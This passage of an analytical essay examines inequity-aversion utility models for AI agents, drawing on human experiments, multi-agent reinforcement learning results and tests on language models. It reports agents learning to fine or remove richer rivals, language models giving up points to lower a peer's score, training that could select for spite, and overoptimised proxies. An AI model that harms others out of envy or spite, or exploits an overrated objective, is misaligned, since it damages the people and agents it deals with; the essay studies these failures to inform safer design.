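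In the ultimatum game, the formula predicted the number of even splits better than it predicted who would propose them. Someone with a β above 0.5 should propose an even split. There were 33 such people, and 29 participants proposed an even split, but only 18 of those 29 had a β above 0.5. The other 11 had a β below 0.5, so their offers fit the formula only if they expected lower offers to be rejected.

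The mismatch was greater in a game about contributing to a shared fund. Each pound a player contributed paid 70 pence to each player, so it cost her 30 pence and reduced her lead by a pound. The model therefore predicts that someone with a β below 0.3 will contribute nothing. The totals were again close, with 20 people having a β that low and 17 contributing nothing. But 13 of the 20 did contribute, and 10 of the 17 who contributed nothing had a higher β.

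With only 61 people, the experiment could have missed a weak link between the weights and later choices. Still, it shows that a match between group totals can hide errors about individuals. Blanco and colleagues could not have noticed those errors if they had tested different people in each game, as most earlier researchers did.

Beranek, Cubitt and Gächter (2015), in *Stated and Revealed Inequality Aversion in Three Subject Pools*, repeated the measurements with 717 people, who were students in Britain and Turkey and online workers in the United States. They also asked participants how satisfied they would be with various outcomes of an imaginary dispute, such as one over how to share the proceeds of an invention. This let them compare the inequality aversion people stated with the aversion they revealed when real money was at stake.

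Estimates of people's envy (dislike of being behind) and guilt (dislike of being ahead) from their ratings of imaginary disputes were only weakly related to estimates from their choices in games. The correlation was 0.13 for envy and 0.28 for guilt, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked people in the same order. In their ratings, between 77 and 87 percent of each group disliked being behind at least as much as being ahead. In the games, more than half of each group disliked being ahead more. People may not take imaginary disputes seriously, or the ratings may measure how they feel about an outcome while the games measure what they will pay to change it. Training an AI on people's ratings could therefore produce a different model of them than training it on their choices.

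The replication is another example of how little an average can reveal. Among the Turkish students, the mean α was 1.23 but the median was only 0.03. Someone with the mean weight would reject an ultimatum offer of 35 percent, while someone with the median weight would accept an offer of 3 percent. These figures exclude more than half of the Turkish sample, who switched back and forth in ways that made their weights impossible to calculate.

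Other evidence is more favourable. Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Preferences Explain Individual Behavior Across Games and Time*, ran experiments with a broad sample of Danes over more than a year. People who had shown concern for others when ahead were more likely to repay trust and contributed more to a shared fund. These preferences predicted behaviour better than any of 21 other characteristics. This doesn't contradict the results of Blanco and colleagues, who tested whether exact weights predicted exact choices. Knowing that someone is generous in one situation can help predict that she will be more generous than others in another, even if nobody can calculate how much she will give.

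The link between measured social preferences and behaviour seems to weaken outside the laboratory. The meta-analysis *Do risk time and social preferences predict sustainable behavior* (2026) found that prosocial preferences predicted environmental behaviour, but describes the overall relationship between laboratory measures and sustainable behaviour as modest. This relationship was stronger when researchers measured preferences in the field or described the choices in terms of real effects.

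### When group accuracy is enough

Defenders of these models can reply that economists designed them to explain patterns across many people, and that the models do this fairly well. *Homo Æqualis* (Barr, Wallace and colleagues, 2009) tested a one-parameter model of inequality aversion on three games in 15 societies, from American undergraduates to hunter-gatherers in the Amazon and the Arctic. Behaviour varied greatly across societies, but the data supported most of the model's predictions.

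A model of how preferences vary across a population can be enough for an AI that needs to describe a group. A system can forecast total contributions to a shared fund without predicting who will contribute, as long as it models a realistic spread of preferences and the fund resembles the situations in which researchers measured them. The same model is a poor basis for an assistant that bargains for one person. The assistant could start from the population's preferences, but it would have to learn from that person's own choices in similar situations, and its mistakes may do more harm once it starts optimising.

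An agent's own motive doesn't have to match human psychology. If an unrealistic envy weight makes simulated agents share a river or an orchard, the designer doesn't need to reject it for differing from the human mean. The designer does have to test how the agent behaves, including in situations it wasn't trained in, and research on people can't replace those tests.

An accurate description of people is not enough to set a standard for judging outcomes, because people disagree about what is fair. Suppose a designer averages the three views about Ann and Ben's money, weighting each by the share of people in the 2007 study who held it. Ann would get about 309 and Ben about 191, a division that none of the three groups considers fair.

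## Choosing what the agent compares

Even with a formula that describes people well, a designer still has to decide what to put into it. The Fehr-Schmidt function compares one person's x with another's, so the designer has to choose whether x means dollars, dollars per hour or something else, whose x counts, and over what period.

Suppose Ann and Ben earn $120 together. Ann works eight hours and Ben works four. Ann could earn at most $90 in a day, while Ben, who has rarer skills, could earn $150. Ben has to spend $20 of his share on medicine. The table shows how much each would get, depending on what an agent equalised.

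| What the agent equalises | Ann | Ben | Guilt weight needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Payoff | $60 | $60 | 0.5 |
| Payoff per hour worked | $80 | $40 | 2.7 |
| Payoff as a share of potential | $45 | $75 | 56 |
| Payoff after medical costs | $50 | $70 | 0.5 |

Ann did two thirds of the work, and the possible divisions give her between $45 and $80. Research on merit and luck suggests that people would disagree about which one is fair.

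The last column shows how large β must be before Ann or Ben, deciding the split alone, would choose that division over keeping more. As in the dictator game, giving away a dollar narrows the gap in payoffs by two dollars. But it narrows the gap in hourly pay by only 1/8 + 1/4 = 0.375, so β must exceed 1/0.375, or about 2.7. A guilt weight estimated from payoffs in money therefore means something different once the designer changes what the agent compares.

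### Whom to compare, and over what period

Fehr and Schmidt call the choice of comparison group "ultimately an empirical question". The choice is fairly easy in a laboratory, where participants arrive as equals, know nothing about each other and get their roles at random. Fehr and Schmidt therefore assume that each participant compares herself with everyone else in the experiment and sees equal shares as fair. Outside the laboratory, they expect social context and closeness to affect the comparison.

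Suppose a warehouse worker earns $20 an hour and has an envy weight of α = 0.5 and a guilt weight of β = 0.3. If she compares herself only with two colleagues on the same wage, she loses nothing to inequality. If the group also includes eight contractors on $12, she loses $1.92 to guilt. Adding two managers on $50 reduces her guilt to $1.60, but she now loses $2.50 to envy. Her total loss has risen from zero to $4.10, mostly from envy, although nobody's pay has changed.

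The period over which the agent compares rewards matters just as much. If the agent compares running scores that fade, the designer sets this period by choosing how fast they fade. In *Fairness over Equality*, a reward loses half its weight after six steps, although episodes last 500 or 1,000 steps, so an agent that did well early soon stops looking privileged. Wei and colleagues instead compare future rewards.

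Some unfairness is visible only over a much longer period. Mohamed and colleagues show this with the game Escape Room, where five agents can each wait, pull a lever or go to the door. An agent that pulls the lever loses one point. If at least three agents pull it at once, the door opens and every agent at the door gets ten points. The best total is 17, with two agents at the door and three at the lever. Agents with social rewards often learned this solution, but the same three agents pulled the lever every time. If all five took turns, each would average 3.4 points.

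Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a record of everyone's average returns over roughly the last hundred episodes, and reduced an agent's gains when it had been ahead. In a group with inequity aversion, the worst-off agent's average rose from −1 to about 1.3. But the total fell from 17 to about 13, because the agents shared the work without coordinating it. Each pulled the lever on the first step about 35 percent of the time, and exactly three did so in only 18 percent of episodes, as expected if they chose independently. Replacing their separate records with one accurate, shared record made little difference, since they still needed a way to agree on whose turn it was.

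### The unit on the screen

People don't use a consistent unit either. In *Equity Concerns are Narrowly Framed*, Exley and Kessler (2020) asked participants to take 80 cents in total from two other people who held small tokens worth one cent and large tokens worth two. In one case, the first person had 140 small and 70 large tokens, and the second had 100 small and 90 large. Both had $2.80, so taking 40 cents from each would have kept them equal.

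Many participants instead equalised whichever token they were handling. With small tokens, they left each person with 80, so the first ended up with $2.20 and the second with $2.60. With large tokens, they left each person with 60, which reversed the totals. Participants equalised one type of token at the expense of equal totals in 28 to 48 percent of decisions, depending on the starting amounts. The pattern held when the stakes were higher and when participants' own money was involved. The published version, Exley and Kessler (2024), also reports it in decisions about taxes.

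An agent trained on such choices could learn to equalise whatever its interface displays. If a scheduling tool shows only hours, the agent might divide the hours equally but give one nurse all the night shifts. Exley and Kessler also found that people equalised time more often than money, so a model with a single weight for inequality would not describe both kinds of choice.

### Agents with unequal roles

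Most of the simulated apple gatherers had the same abilities and got the same reward for an apple, so a gap in rewards was a reasonable sign that one of them was taking too much. *Fairness over Equality* examines what happens when abilities or rewards per apple differ.

In the example, two prisoners can each stay silent or betray the other. One has a previous conviction, which adds five years to his sentence whatever happens. The last column of the table shows each prisoner's result rescaled so that 0 is his own worst outcome and 1 is his best.

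| First prisoner | Repeat offender | Years served | Rescaled results |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Silent | Silent | 1 and 6 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
| Silent | Betrays | 3 and 5 | 0 and 1 |
| Betrays | Silent | 0 and 8 | 1 and 0 |
| Betrays | Betrays | 2 and 7 | 0.33 and 0.33 |

If the repeat offender betrays a silent partner, he still serves longer than his victim, so comparing years makes him look like the disadvantaged one. Envy also gives him a stronger reason to betray. Without envy, betrayal shortens his sentence by one year. With α = 0.5, his total penalty is 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.5 if he stays silent and 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 if he betrays, a reduction of 2.5.

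The rescaled results remove this incentive. When both prisoners stay silent, they are level, but one who betrays a silent partner is ahead by 1 and incurs a guilt penalty. That penalty outweighs the year he saves only if β exceeds 1.

The researchers apply the same idea to learning agents by rescaling each agent's running score:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score now} - \text{lowest so far}}{\text{highest so far} - \text{lowest so far}}$$

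Each agent's score is rescaled using that agent's own lowest and highest scores. The agent then compares its rescaled score with everyone else's, using either inequity aversion or social value orientation.

Rescaling also fixes an ambiguity in the social value angle. An agent that earns 10 while the others average −5 looks selfish, and one that loses 10 while the others average 5 looks extremely generous, but both have an angle of about −27 degrees. Rescaled scores are never negative, so these cases no longer give the same angle.

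The researchers also multiply each agent's social penalties by a number that depends on its role, so that agents with more influence are held to a stricter standard. To let agents work without full information, the researchers have each one read the scores of the agents it can see and get older estimates of the other scores from those agents.

They tested the three changes together in two games, with ten training runs for each method. In Coins, a red agent and a blue agent collect coins of both colours. An agent gets one point for any coin it takes, but loses two points when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. In the unequal version, one agent gets 0.5 points per coin and the other gets 1.5. The low-reward agent loses one point when the other takes its coin, and the high-reward agent loses three.

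Even if both agents take only their own coins, the high-reward agent soon gets ahead. The low-reward agent can then steal one coin to narrow the gap by 3.5 points. Ordinary inequity aversion produced some cooperation in this version, and social value orientation helped only a little. With the corrected form of inequity aversion, both agents learned to take only their own coins.

The other game was a version of Harvest with ten agents, half of which got 0.5 points per apple and half 1.5. Agents could fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents received such large envy penalties that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples. Under social value orientation, the low-reward agents fired specifically at the high-reward ones, because removing them narrowed the gap. Under the corrected methods, this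 targeting disappeared and both groups gathered apples.

Unequal abilities caused similar problems. When half the agents in Harvest had a wider beam, inequity aversion increased total returns but widened the gap between the two groups. The corrected version largely removed that gap. In a version of Coins where thefts by one of the agents made only coins of that agent's colour appear for 25 steps, the corrected methods reached cooperation faster than the originals.

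These results are good evidence that comparing raw rewards can punish the wrong agent, but weaker evidence for the rescaling, because the corrected agents' inequity penalties were also multiplied by a number that depended on their role. In Coins with unequal rewards, the researchers set this multiplier by hand to 12 for the high-reward agent and 4 for the other. They suggest that future agents could learn these values.

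The correction also settles a moral question, because it lets a high-reward agent earn three times as much per apple without guilt, as long as both agents do equally well by their own standards. That makes sense if the designer wants a motive that discourages cheating. It is much harder to defend as a standard for dividing income among people, since someone who has never had much would count as well off whenever she came close to the most she had ever had.

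### Judging others by one's own reward

The corrected agents can still read the reward of any agent they see. People can't read each other's rewards, and rival manufacturers have no reason to share their cars' objectives. Mohamed and colleagues therefore let each agent observe what the others see and do during training, but not their rewards.

Each agent learns a model f of its own reward. The model predicts the reward from what the agent saw (o), what it did (a) and what it saw next (o′). To judge how agent j is doing, agent i puts j's experience into its own model:

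$$\hat{r}_{ij} = f_i(o_j, a_j, o_j')$$

The result is the reward that i would expect in j's place. An agent that spends all its time cleaning might forget how rewarding it is to eat an apple, so each agent also keeps training on its own past rewarded moments. The estimates then replace the others' true rewards in an ordinary social preference. An agent can add the resulting term to its reward, or use the estimates to decide how strongly to reinforce each action.

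In Escape Room, selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. Agents with estimated rewards could recognise that an open door was worth ten points to whichever agent stood there, and the best reached the maximum of 17. But with five or more agents, only two or three of the 16 variants came within 10 percent of the maximum.

The clearest gain was in Cleanup, where estimated rewards and a forecast together raised the poorest inequity-averse agent's earnings from 96 points to 252. Much of that gain came from the forecast, since adding it to the estimates roughly doubled the group's production.

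Commons Harvest was the exception. The best prosocial agents with estimated rewards collected 416 points in total, about twice as many as selfish agents but well below the 657 collected by prosocial agents that observed true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues think the estimates were worst here because the 50-point penalty for being hit by a beam dominated what the reward model learned. The higher total with true rewards helped few agents, though. One agent took about 560 of the 657 points and the poorest got less than one, while the poorest agent with estimated rewards got about eight.

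In all these tests, all agents valued the same events equally. Mohamed and colleagues then changed Cleanup so that two of the five agents got two points per apple instead of one. An agent that estimated the others' rewards from its own would now misjudge some of them. The lowest-earning agent still earned more with estimates than with true rewards, with 224 versus 117 under inequity aversion and 101 versus 1 under prosocial rewards.

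This doesn't show that the misjudgement is harmless, because even agents that observed the true rewards ignored the difference in values. As a result, the two high-value agents ate about as many apples as the others and got about twice the return. A fair test of whether the misjudgement is harmless would need agents that act on the difference when they can see it, and Mohamed and colleagues leave that question open.

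For example, suppose Ann gets one unit of welfare from an apple and Ben gets two. If Ann wants to share 12 apples so that both are equally well off, she should keep eight and give Ben four. If she assumes Ben values apples as much as she does, she will give him six, which leaves him twice as well off as she is. Some people would still call that split fair. But if Ben is allergic to apples, Ann will believe she has helped him when she has given him nothing he can use.

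People make similar mistakes when they have real power over others. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2021), participants decided which payments, available at different times, another person could choose from. They often removed the impatient options, even though they could have given advice instead, and believed this benefited the other person. They seemed to be steering others towards their own ideals. Their choices also predicted which real paternalistic policies they supported.

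An artificial agent may have even less in common with the people it judges, and the method works only if both gain or lose from the same events. If a hospital's scheduling system earns reward for every shift it fills, its model of its own reward would rate an extra shift as good for an exhausted nurse.

### What an agent could observe about people

People have no reward signal that an agent can read, so an agent that serves them needs a substitute. Money is the easiest to observe, but it leaves out time, health and working conditions, and a dollar does more for some people than for others. In the first example, equal payoffs leave Ben with only $40 after he buys his medicine.

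Economists sometimes adjust for such differences by calculating the income each person would need, at fixed prices, to be as well off as they are now. Caradonna and Raines argue in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) that there is little justification for comparing these figures between people, even though they are all in dollars. In their example, two tax reforms raise the same revenue, but adding up the dollar figures favours one reform, while adding up utilities that share a common unit favours the other.

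An agent could ask people how satisfied they are instead of guessing their tastes from its own. But people use rating scales differently. Suppose Ann's ratings have always been between 2 and 6 and Ben's between 6 and 9, and today Ann says 5 and Ben says 7, so Ben seems better off. If the agent rescales each rating to the person's own range, as in *Fairness over Equality*, Ann scores 0.75 and Ben 0.33, so Ann seems better off. This is right if Ann is a strict rater, but if her ratings are lower because her life has been harder than Ben's, the rescaling hides that. People can also get used to bad conditions and report that they are satisfied.

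The remaining option is to infer welfare from people's choices. Ann's choices can show how much she prefers one outcome to another, especially if the agent sees which risks she accepts, but not how her gains compare with Ben's. Caradonna and Raines treat utilities as comparable only if some common change, such as an extra dollar in simple cases, adds the same amount to everyone's utility. Often several different changes could serve as this unit of comparison, and the ranking of outcomes can depend on which one is used.

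Suppose an agent infers that plan X is worth 6 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and that plan Y is worth 3 to Ann and 2 to Ben. Adding these numbers favours X, by 6 to 5. But the agent could also rescale each person's values to run from 0 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best. If the worst is worth 0 to each of them, and the best is worth 10 to Ann and 2 to Ben, then Y wins, by 1.3 to 0.6. The agent can't learn which scale to use from more data on their choices, because both scales fit every choice that Ann and Ben make.

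## When optimising an envy term rewards harm

An agent that optimises the Fehr-Schmidt function can do harm even when the designer has settled the unit, the comparison group and the period, and has set exactly the weights she wants. The envy term measures only how far behind the agent is, so the agent can close a gap by earning more or by making its rival poorer, and it has a reason to choose whichever is easier.

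### What harm is worth to an envious agent

Take an agent with a single rival who has more. The agent pays c to destroy h of the rival's payoff and is still behind afterwards. Its own payoff falls by c and the gap shrinks by h − c, so its utility changes by α(h − c) − c. This is positive whenever

$$\frac{c}{h} < \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

At the average human envy weight of 0.467, the agent gains from any harm that costs it less than about 32 cents per dollar destroyed. At α = 5, the weight that worked best for the simulated apple gatherers, the limit is 83 cents.

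Suppose Ann has four dollars and Ben has ten, and each dollar Ann spends destroys four of Ben's. With the average envy weight, her utility starts at 4 − 0.467 × 6, or about 1.2. If she spends two dollars, each of them ends up with two and her utility rises to 2, although their combined money falls from fourteen dollars to four. She stops there because further harm would cost her money and put her ahead of Ben.

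Ann would rather earn than destroy if both were equally easy. While she is behind, earning a dollar adds 1.47 to her utility and destroying a dollar adds 0.47, so destruction has to be about three times as easy before she prefers it. At α = 5, it has to be only 1.2 times as easy. A more capable agent has the same threshold, but many things are easier to break than to make, and the agent may find easier ways to do harm.

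Harm pays less in a larger group. An agent that is behind all N − 1 others falls further behind every one of them when it pays c, while the harm closes only one gap. The limit becomes

$$\frac{c}{h} < \frac{\alpha}{(N-1)(1+\alpha)}$$

In a group of five, that limit is 8 cents per dollar destroyed at the human average and 21 cents at α = 5. In Harvest, an agent that fires the beam loses one point for every 50 it destroys, equivalent to 2 cents per dollar and well below both limits. An agent in last place gains from firing if its envy weight is above about 0.09, so it's no surprise that envious agents fined their rivals so often.

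An agent in second place has more reason to attack the leader, because the cost puts it further behind only one rival. With the apple gatherers' weights and five agents, its limit is 56 cents. Group size makes no difference if a single payment of c takes h from every rival, because N − 1 drops out of the formula and the limit returns to 32 or 83 cents.

### Levelling down

A planner that adds up everyone's Fehr-Schmidt utilities has no payoff of its own and nobody to envy, but it can still gain from destruction. Suppose everyone has the same weights and the planner destroys one dollar belonging to the richest person, who remains the richest. Each of the other n − 1 people gains α/(n − 1) from the smaller gap, which adds up to α. The richest person loses the dollar but is relieved of some guilt, a net loss of 1 − β. The sum therefore changes by

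$$\alpha + \beta - 1$$

If α + β exceeds 1, the planner should level down, whatever the size of the group. Levelling down means reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off while nobody gains materially. The table applies both tests to the weights from the earlier comparison of human estimates and tuned values.

| Source of the weights | Most an agent would pay to destroy a rival's dollar | α + β | Would the planner level down? |
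|---|---:|---:|---|
| All human estimates | $0.32 | 0.80 | No |
| Games between players | $0.45 | 1.06 | Yes |
| Choices by one person | $0.19 | 0.61 | No |
| Tuned for apple gatherers | $0.83 | 5.05 | Yes |

The overall human average weights do not reward harm, but the averages from games between players just barely do. A designer could therefore turn a harmless planner into a destructive one by taking the weights from a different set of experiments.

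Averages also hide what happens to particular people. When two people have different weights, the planner gains by destroying the richer one's money if the poorer one's α plus the richer one's β exceeds 1. Suppose they have four dollars and ten. With average weights, their utilities add up to about 9.2, and reducing the richer person to four dollars would lower the sum to 8, so the planner destroys nothing. If the poorer person's α is 0.5 and the richer person's β is 0.6, the utilities add up to 7.4, and the planner can raise the sum to 8 by destroying six dollars. In the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed in 1999, the two weights would add up to more than 1 in 43 percent of randomly matched pairs.

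A planner that can move money doesn't need to destroy it, since giving each person seven dollars scores 14. Levelling down becomes a danger with things that nobody can transfer, such as health or talent. Under the same condition, the planner also scores higher by withholding free benefits from whoever is best off. A hospital system that used such a sum might decline to offer a treatment that only its healthiest patient could use. People would probably notice this less easily than open destruction.

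### The case for being willing to punish

Defenders of the envy term can reply that an agent willing to give up some of its own payoff to harm others seldom has to do so, because others take its threats seriously. Fehr and Schmidt show how this works in a game where players contribute to a common fund. Across a dozen experiments without punishment, 73 percent of players contributed nothing in the final round. In an experiment by Fehr and Gächter where players could pay to fine one another, about 80 percent contributed everything in the final round. Selfish players would never pay for a fine in the last round, because it couldn't benefit them later.

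Fehr and Schmidt prove that one inequity-averse player can be enough to keep a group of selfish players contributing to a shared fund. Suppose four players have 20 coins each, and every coin contributed pays 0.4 coins to each of them. If all contribute everything, each ends up with 32. If one keeps his coins, he ends up with 44 and the others with 24. Suppose the inequity-averse player can fine him, at a cost to her of a tenth of a coin for each coin she removes. She can spend 2.2 coins to remove 22.2 of his, which leaves them both with 21.8. He would have had more if he had contributed, so if he expects the fine, he will contribute and she won't need to impose it.

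The enforcer's threat is credible only if a fine costs her less than α/((n − 1)(1 + α)) per coin removed. The same limit applies to harm by an agent that is behind everyone else. Under this formula, a designer therefore can't increase an agent's ability to deter without equally increasing its readiness to do harm.

The defence therefore depends on who gets hurt. In the fund game, everyone starts with the same amount, and a player can get ahead only by contributing less than the others, so the envied player is always a free-rider. In other settings, the person ahead may have worked harder or been lucky, and the envy term rewards harming that person just as much.

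The enforcer must also want to contribute when the others do, which requires her guilt weight, β, plus the fund's return on a coin to be at least 1. With a return of 0.4, β must be at least 0.6. An agent with the apple gatherers' weights (α = 5, β = 0.05) is far below that threshold, so it would be willing to fine free-riders in this game but would prefer to keep its own coins.

Experiments with people indicate that punishment raises contributions but does not always make groups better off. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, 2025) reports on 7,100 people who played under 360 different sets of rules. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on players' earnings ranged from a gain of 43 percent to a loss of 44 percent, depending on combinations of the game's features. For example, how much a longer game helped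 depended on whether players could communicate.

Theory is similarly divided. In the evolutionary model of *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026), harsher punishment of defectors increases both the share of reciprocators in the population and the group's welfare. But the punishers in that model follow a rule about conduct, which an envy term lacks. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) cites experiments in which players punished contributors in many of the places studied, and cooperation broke down when those who had been fined could retaliate. It also cites some evolutionary models in which punishment stops helping cooperation once players can punish anyone, including cooperators.

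### When harm becomes a goal

Envy stops motivating harm once the agent has caught up, but an agent that values harm for its own sake has no such stopping point. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least in some circumstances, wants to thwart what others want as an end in itself. This definition covers general malice, hatred of a particular group, and a desire for revenge whether or not revenge does any good. It arguably also covers an agent with an envy term while it is behind.

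Macé and colleagues worry most about conflict between powerful AI systems. Spite reduces the utility an agent loses from the destruction in a fight and makes winning more rewarding. Suppose two agents dispute $10, and one of them can either accept $4, leaving $6 for the other, or fight. A fight destroys half the money and gives each side an even chance of taking the rest. A selfish agent settles, since fighting brings $2.50 on average. If an agent gains one point of utility for each dollar it gets and loses half a point for each dollar the other gets, the settlement is worth 4 − 3 = 1 to it and the fight is worth 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25 on average, so it fights.

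Envy would lead an agent with the apple gatherers' weights to turn down this fight, because losing would leave it far behind. But the agent would also rather see all ten dollars destroyed than accept four while the other gets six.

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training might select for spite. Spite can benefit an agent when others give way because they believe it will fight regardless of the consequences. Training may also reward harm directly, for instance by keeping whichever agent scores highest in a group, since an agent can come first by lowering the others' scores. A system that learns from human examples may pick up the human desire for revenge. Finally, a system may extend a useful habit, such as retaliation, to situations where it serves no purpose.

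Human revenge may be an example of this last problem. A review that Macé and colleagues cite found that people base a punishment more on the seriousness of the offence than on how well the punishment will deter, and that they take revenge even on partners they will never meet again. Successful deterrence can also hide the problem during training. Suppose agents learn to answer a single betrayal with permanent punishment. If they all cooperate from then on, nobody carries out the punishment, so training never corrects its severity. The enforcer's fines in the fund game also go untested as long as everyone contributes.

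To reduce these pressures, Macé and colleagues suggest giving agents some reward for others' gains, selecting agents on absolute instead of relative scores, and searching for situations that provoke spite so that training can penalise it. Developers could also use fewer zero-sum games and filter vengeful examples out of human data. The researchers hope that preferences are more stable than other parts of an agent's behaviour, so that removing spite might limit the damage even if the agent's other goals turned out wrong. They are not confident that this would work in a system whose designers had already lost control of its goals.

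### Tests on language models

Taylor's 2024 *Measurement Research Agenda* set out the same group's plans to measure spite, vengefulness and excessive punishment in language models. Her colleague Maxime Riché was already training a model to be spiteful in simple games and checking whether the spite spread to other settings. The group's newer plan, the *Model Persona Research Agenda*, focuses less on measuring such traits and more on how they emerge and how developers can steer them.

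Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *neuralFOMO*, asking eight language models to choose among four ways of giving points to themselves and a peer. Each model could revise its answer after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after learning what the peer had supposedly chosen. Llama-4-Maverick moved towards options that sacrificed some of its own points to reduce the peer's. Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower the score of a peer that had made an aggressive choice.

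Mistral-Small-3.2-24B kept choosing the same option, and Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe it as cooperative. But in one version of the game, that option gave the model 4 points and the peer 2, when the model could have chosen 5 for itself and 7 for the peer. It gave up one point to leave the peer with five fewer. A person with average Fehr-Schmidt weights would choose 5 and 7, because its utility is about 4.1, compared with 3.3 for 4 and 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the same choice as Mistral and gave its small lead over the peer as one of the reasons. This version had no equal split, so we can't tell from this test whether either model wanted fairness or an advantage.

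Evidence from games with punishment is similarly mixed. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that models contributed slightly less to a common fund when they could fine others. Models that contributed more tended to receive more fines. In people, this can be revenge by free-riders who have been fined. Where the pattern was strongest, the models showed it from the first round, when there were no earlier fines to avenge. But its direction changed with model size and its strength depended on the wording, so it is weak evidence of a stable motive.

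Whether an envious agent attacks depends on how much it must pay to cause harm. The preprint *Outraged AI* compares 4,068 language model agents with 1,159 adults who could pay to punish unfairness between other people. It concludes that the models prioritised emotion over cost. If that holds more widely, making punishment expensive would restrain such models less than the formula predicts. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that models with explicit reasoning cooperated less and did less to enforce norms than models without it.

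A model's motives can also shift without anyone intending it. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its own payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and it also became more selfish in the dictator game and on a test of social value orientation. This makes it more plausible that trained spite would spread to other tasks, although selfishness is not spite. Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) fitted the Fehr-Schmidt function to language models and found more inequality aversion than people usually show. This aversion changed when they hid the social context or altered the models' internal activity, so a developer who checked that α + β was below 1 under one set of instructions would have to check again under another.

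### What each remedy gives up

The simplest remedy is to set α to zero. Then, as long as β is below 1, no agent gains from harming a rival and no planner gains from levelling down. Harsanyi wanted this change on moral grounds, and it resembles Byrnes's plan to leave out rewards for an enemy's suffering.

Without α, a bargaining agent has no reason to refuse an insulting offer or to fine a free-rider in the last round. Macé and colleagues accept that rivals might offer worse deals to an AI they see as less spiteful. They expect the effect to be small, because rivals often can't observe an AI's preferences or have already committed to a strategy. This also weakens the case for keeping α, since a willingness to punish can't deter rivals who don't know about it. That willingness matters more when agents meet repeatedly and can learn from being fined, as they did in Harvest.

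A cap on α works well for a planner. If everyone has the average guilt weight (β) of 0.331, any α below 0.67 rules out levelling down. If people differ, the highest α plus the highest β must stay below 1. However, the cap makes the planner give too little weight to how much people suffer from being behind if their true α is above it.

For an agent with a rival, the safe cap on α depends on what the agent must pay to harm that rival. If the cheapest way to destroy a dollar of the rival's money costs 20 cents, α must stay below 0.25. If the agent finds a way that costs two cents, the cap falls to about 0.02, and if harm is free, α must be zero. A designer who sets the cap from the prices she knows about is assuming that the agent won't find a cheaper method.

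She could instead keep α and remove the agent's means of doing harm. When nine proposers competed for one responder, envy had no effect because no proposer could spoil a rival's deal. Fehr and Schmidt consider a variant in which the winner can withdraw his offer after the responder accepts it, which destroys the whole sum. An envious winner might withdraw an offer that leaves him with much less than the responder, so the responder may prefer an even split to a higher offer. Removing the option to withdraw makes envy harmless, but it also removes the pressure towards equality. It is hard to remove every means of harm from an agent that carries out tasks. Fehr and Schmidt note that an employee can answer a low wage with low effort, and an AI agent could similarly harm someone by doing a task badly.

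The remaining remedy is to let an agent punish only when punishment serves a further purpose. An early example is learning tit-for-tat, which Clifton and Riché developed at the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. The agent follows a plan that maximises a measure of everyone's welfare, and punishes its counterpart when it detects that the counterpart has departed from the plan. In two simulated social dilemmas, such agents cooperated with each other and avoided exploitation by agents that defected. Because the agent punishes conduct, it does not punish a counterpart merely for being richer.

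The agent has to infer from limited observations whether its counterpart is cooperating, and a mistake means punishing an innocent party. Its threat to punish also loses the credibility that envy provides, because punishment cannot change anything after a betrayal in the last round, and a counterpart who knows this can betray safely. A designer could commit the agent in advance to punish anyway, but Macé and colleagues think such policies may be difficult to train. These policies would also complicate the most obvious test for spite, which is whether an agent still punishes when deterrence is impossible, because an agent keeping its commitment would punish too.

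## What errors in the model do under optimisation

The calculations about levelling down and punishment took the weights as known. In practice a designer has to estimate them from people's behaviour, and every estimate is somewhat wrong. A slightly wrong model can still predict choices well, because most predictions concern ordinary cases where its errors are small. But an optimiser picks whichever option the model rates highest, however unusual, and an option can come first because it is good or because the model overrates it.

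### Why the best score is too good

Suppose an agent picks the highest-scoring of 100 plans. The plans' true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors are independent of those values and have the same standard deviation. On average, the chosen plan scores about 3.5 but has a true value of only about 1.8. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general rule that the top-scoring option's true advantage is, on average, its measured advantage multiplied by the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences, which is half in this example.

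The agent still does better than random choice, but it misses the best plan, worth about 2.5, and overestimates the value of the plan it chooses. If carrying out any plan subtracts 2 from its value, the agent will go ahead with one that produces a net loss.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the model is exactly right about 999 plans in 1,000 but overrates the remaining one by 20, perhaps because someone entered a payoff in cents instead of dollars. The table shows the average true value of the plan the agent picks as it considers more plans.

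| Plans searched | Best plan available | Plan picked, normal errors | Plan picked, rare large errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

A wider search always helps when the model's errors are normally distributed, but when errors are rare and large, it helps only until the agent is likely to find an overrated plan, which then outscores every good one. Optimising a proxy so far that the true goal stops improving or gets worse is called overoptimisation.

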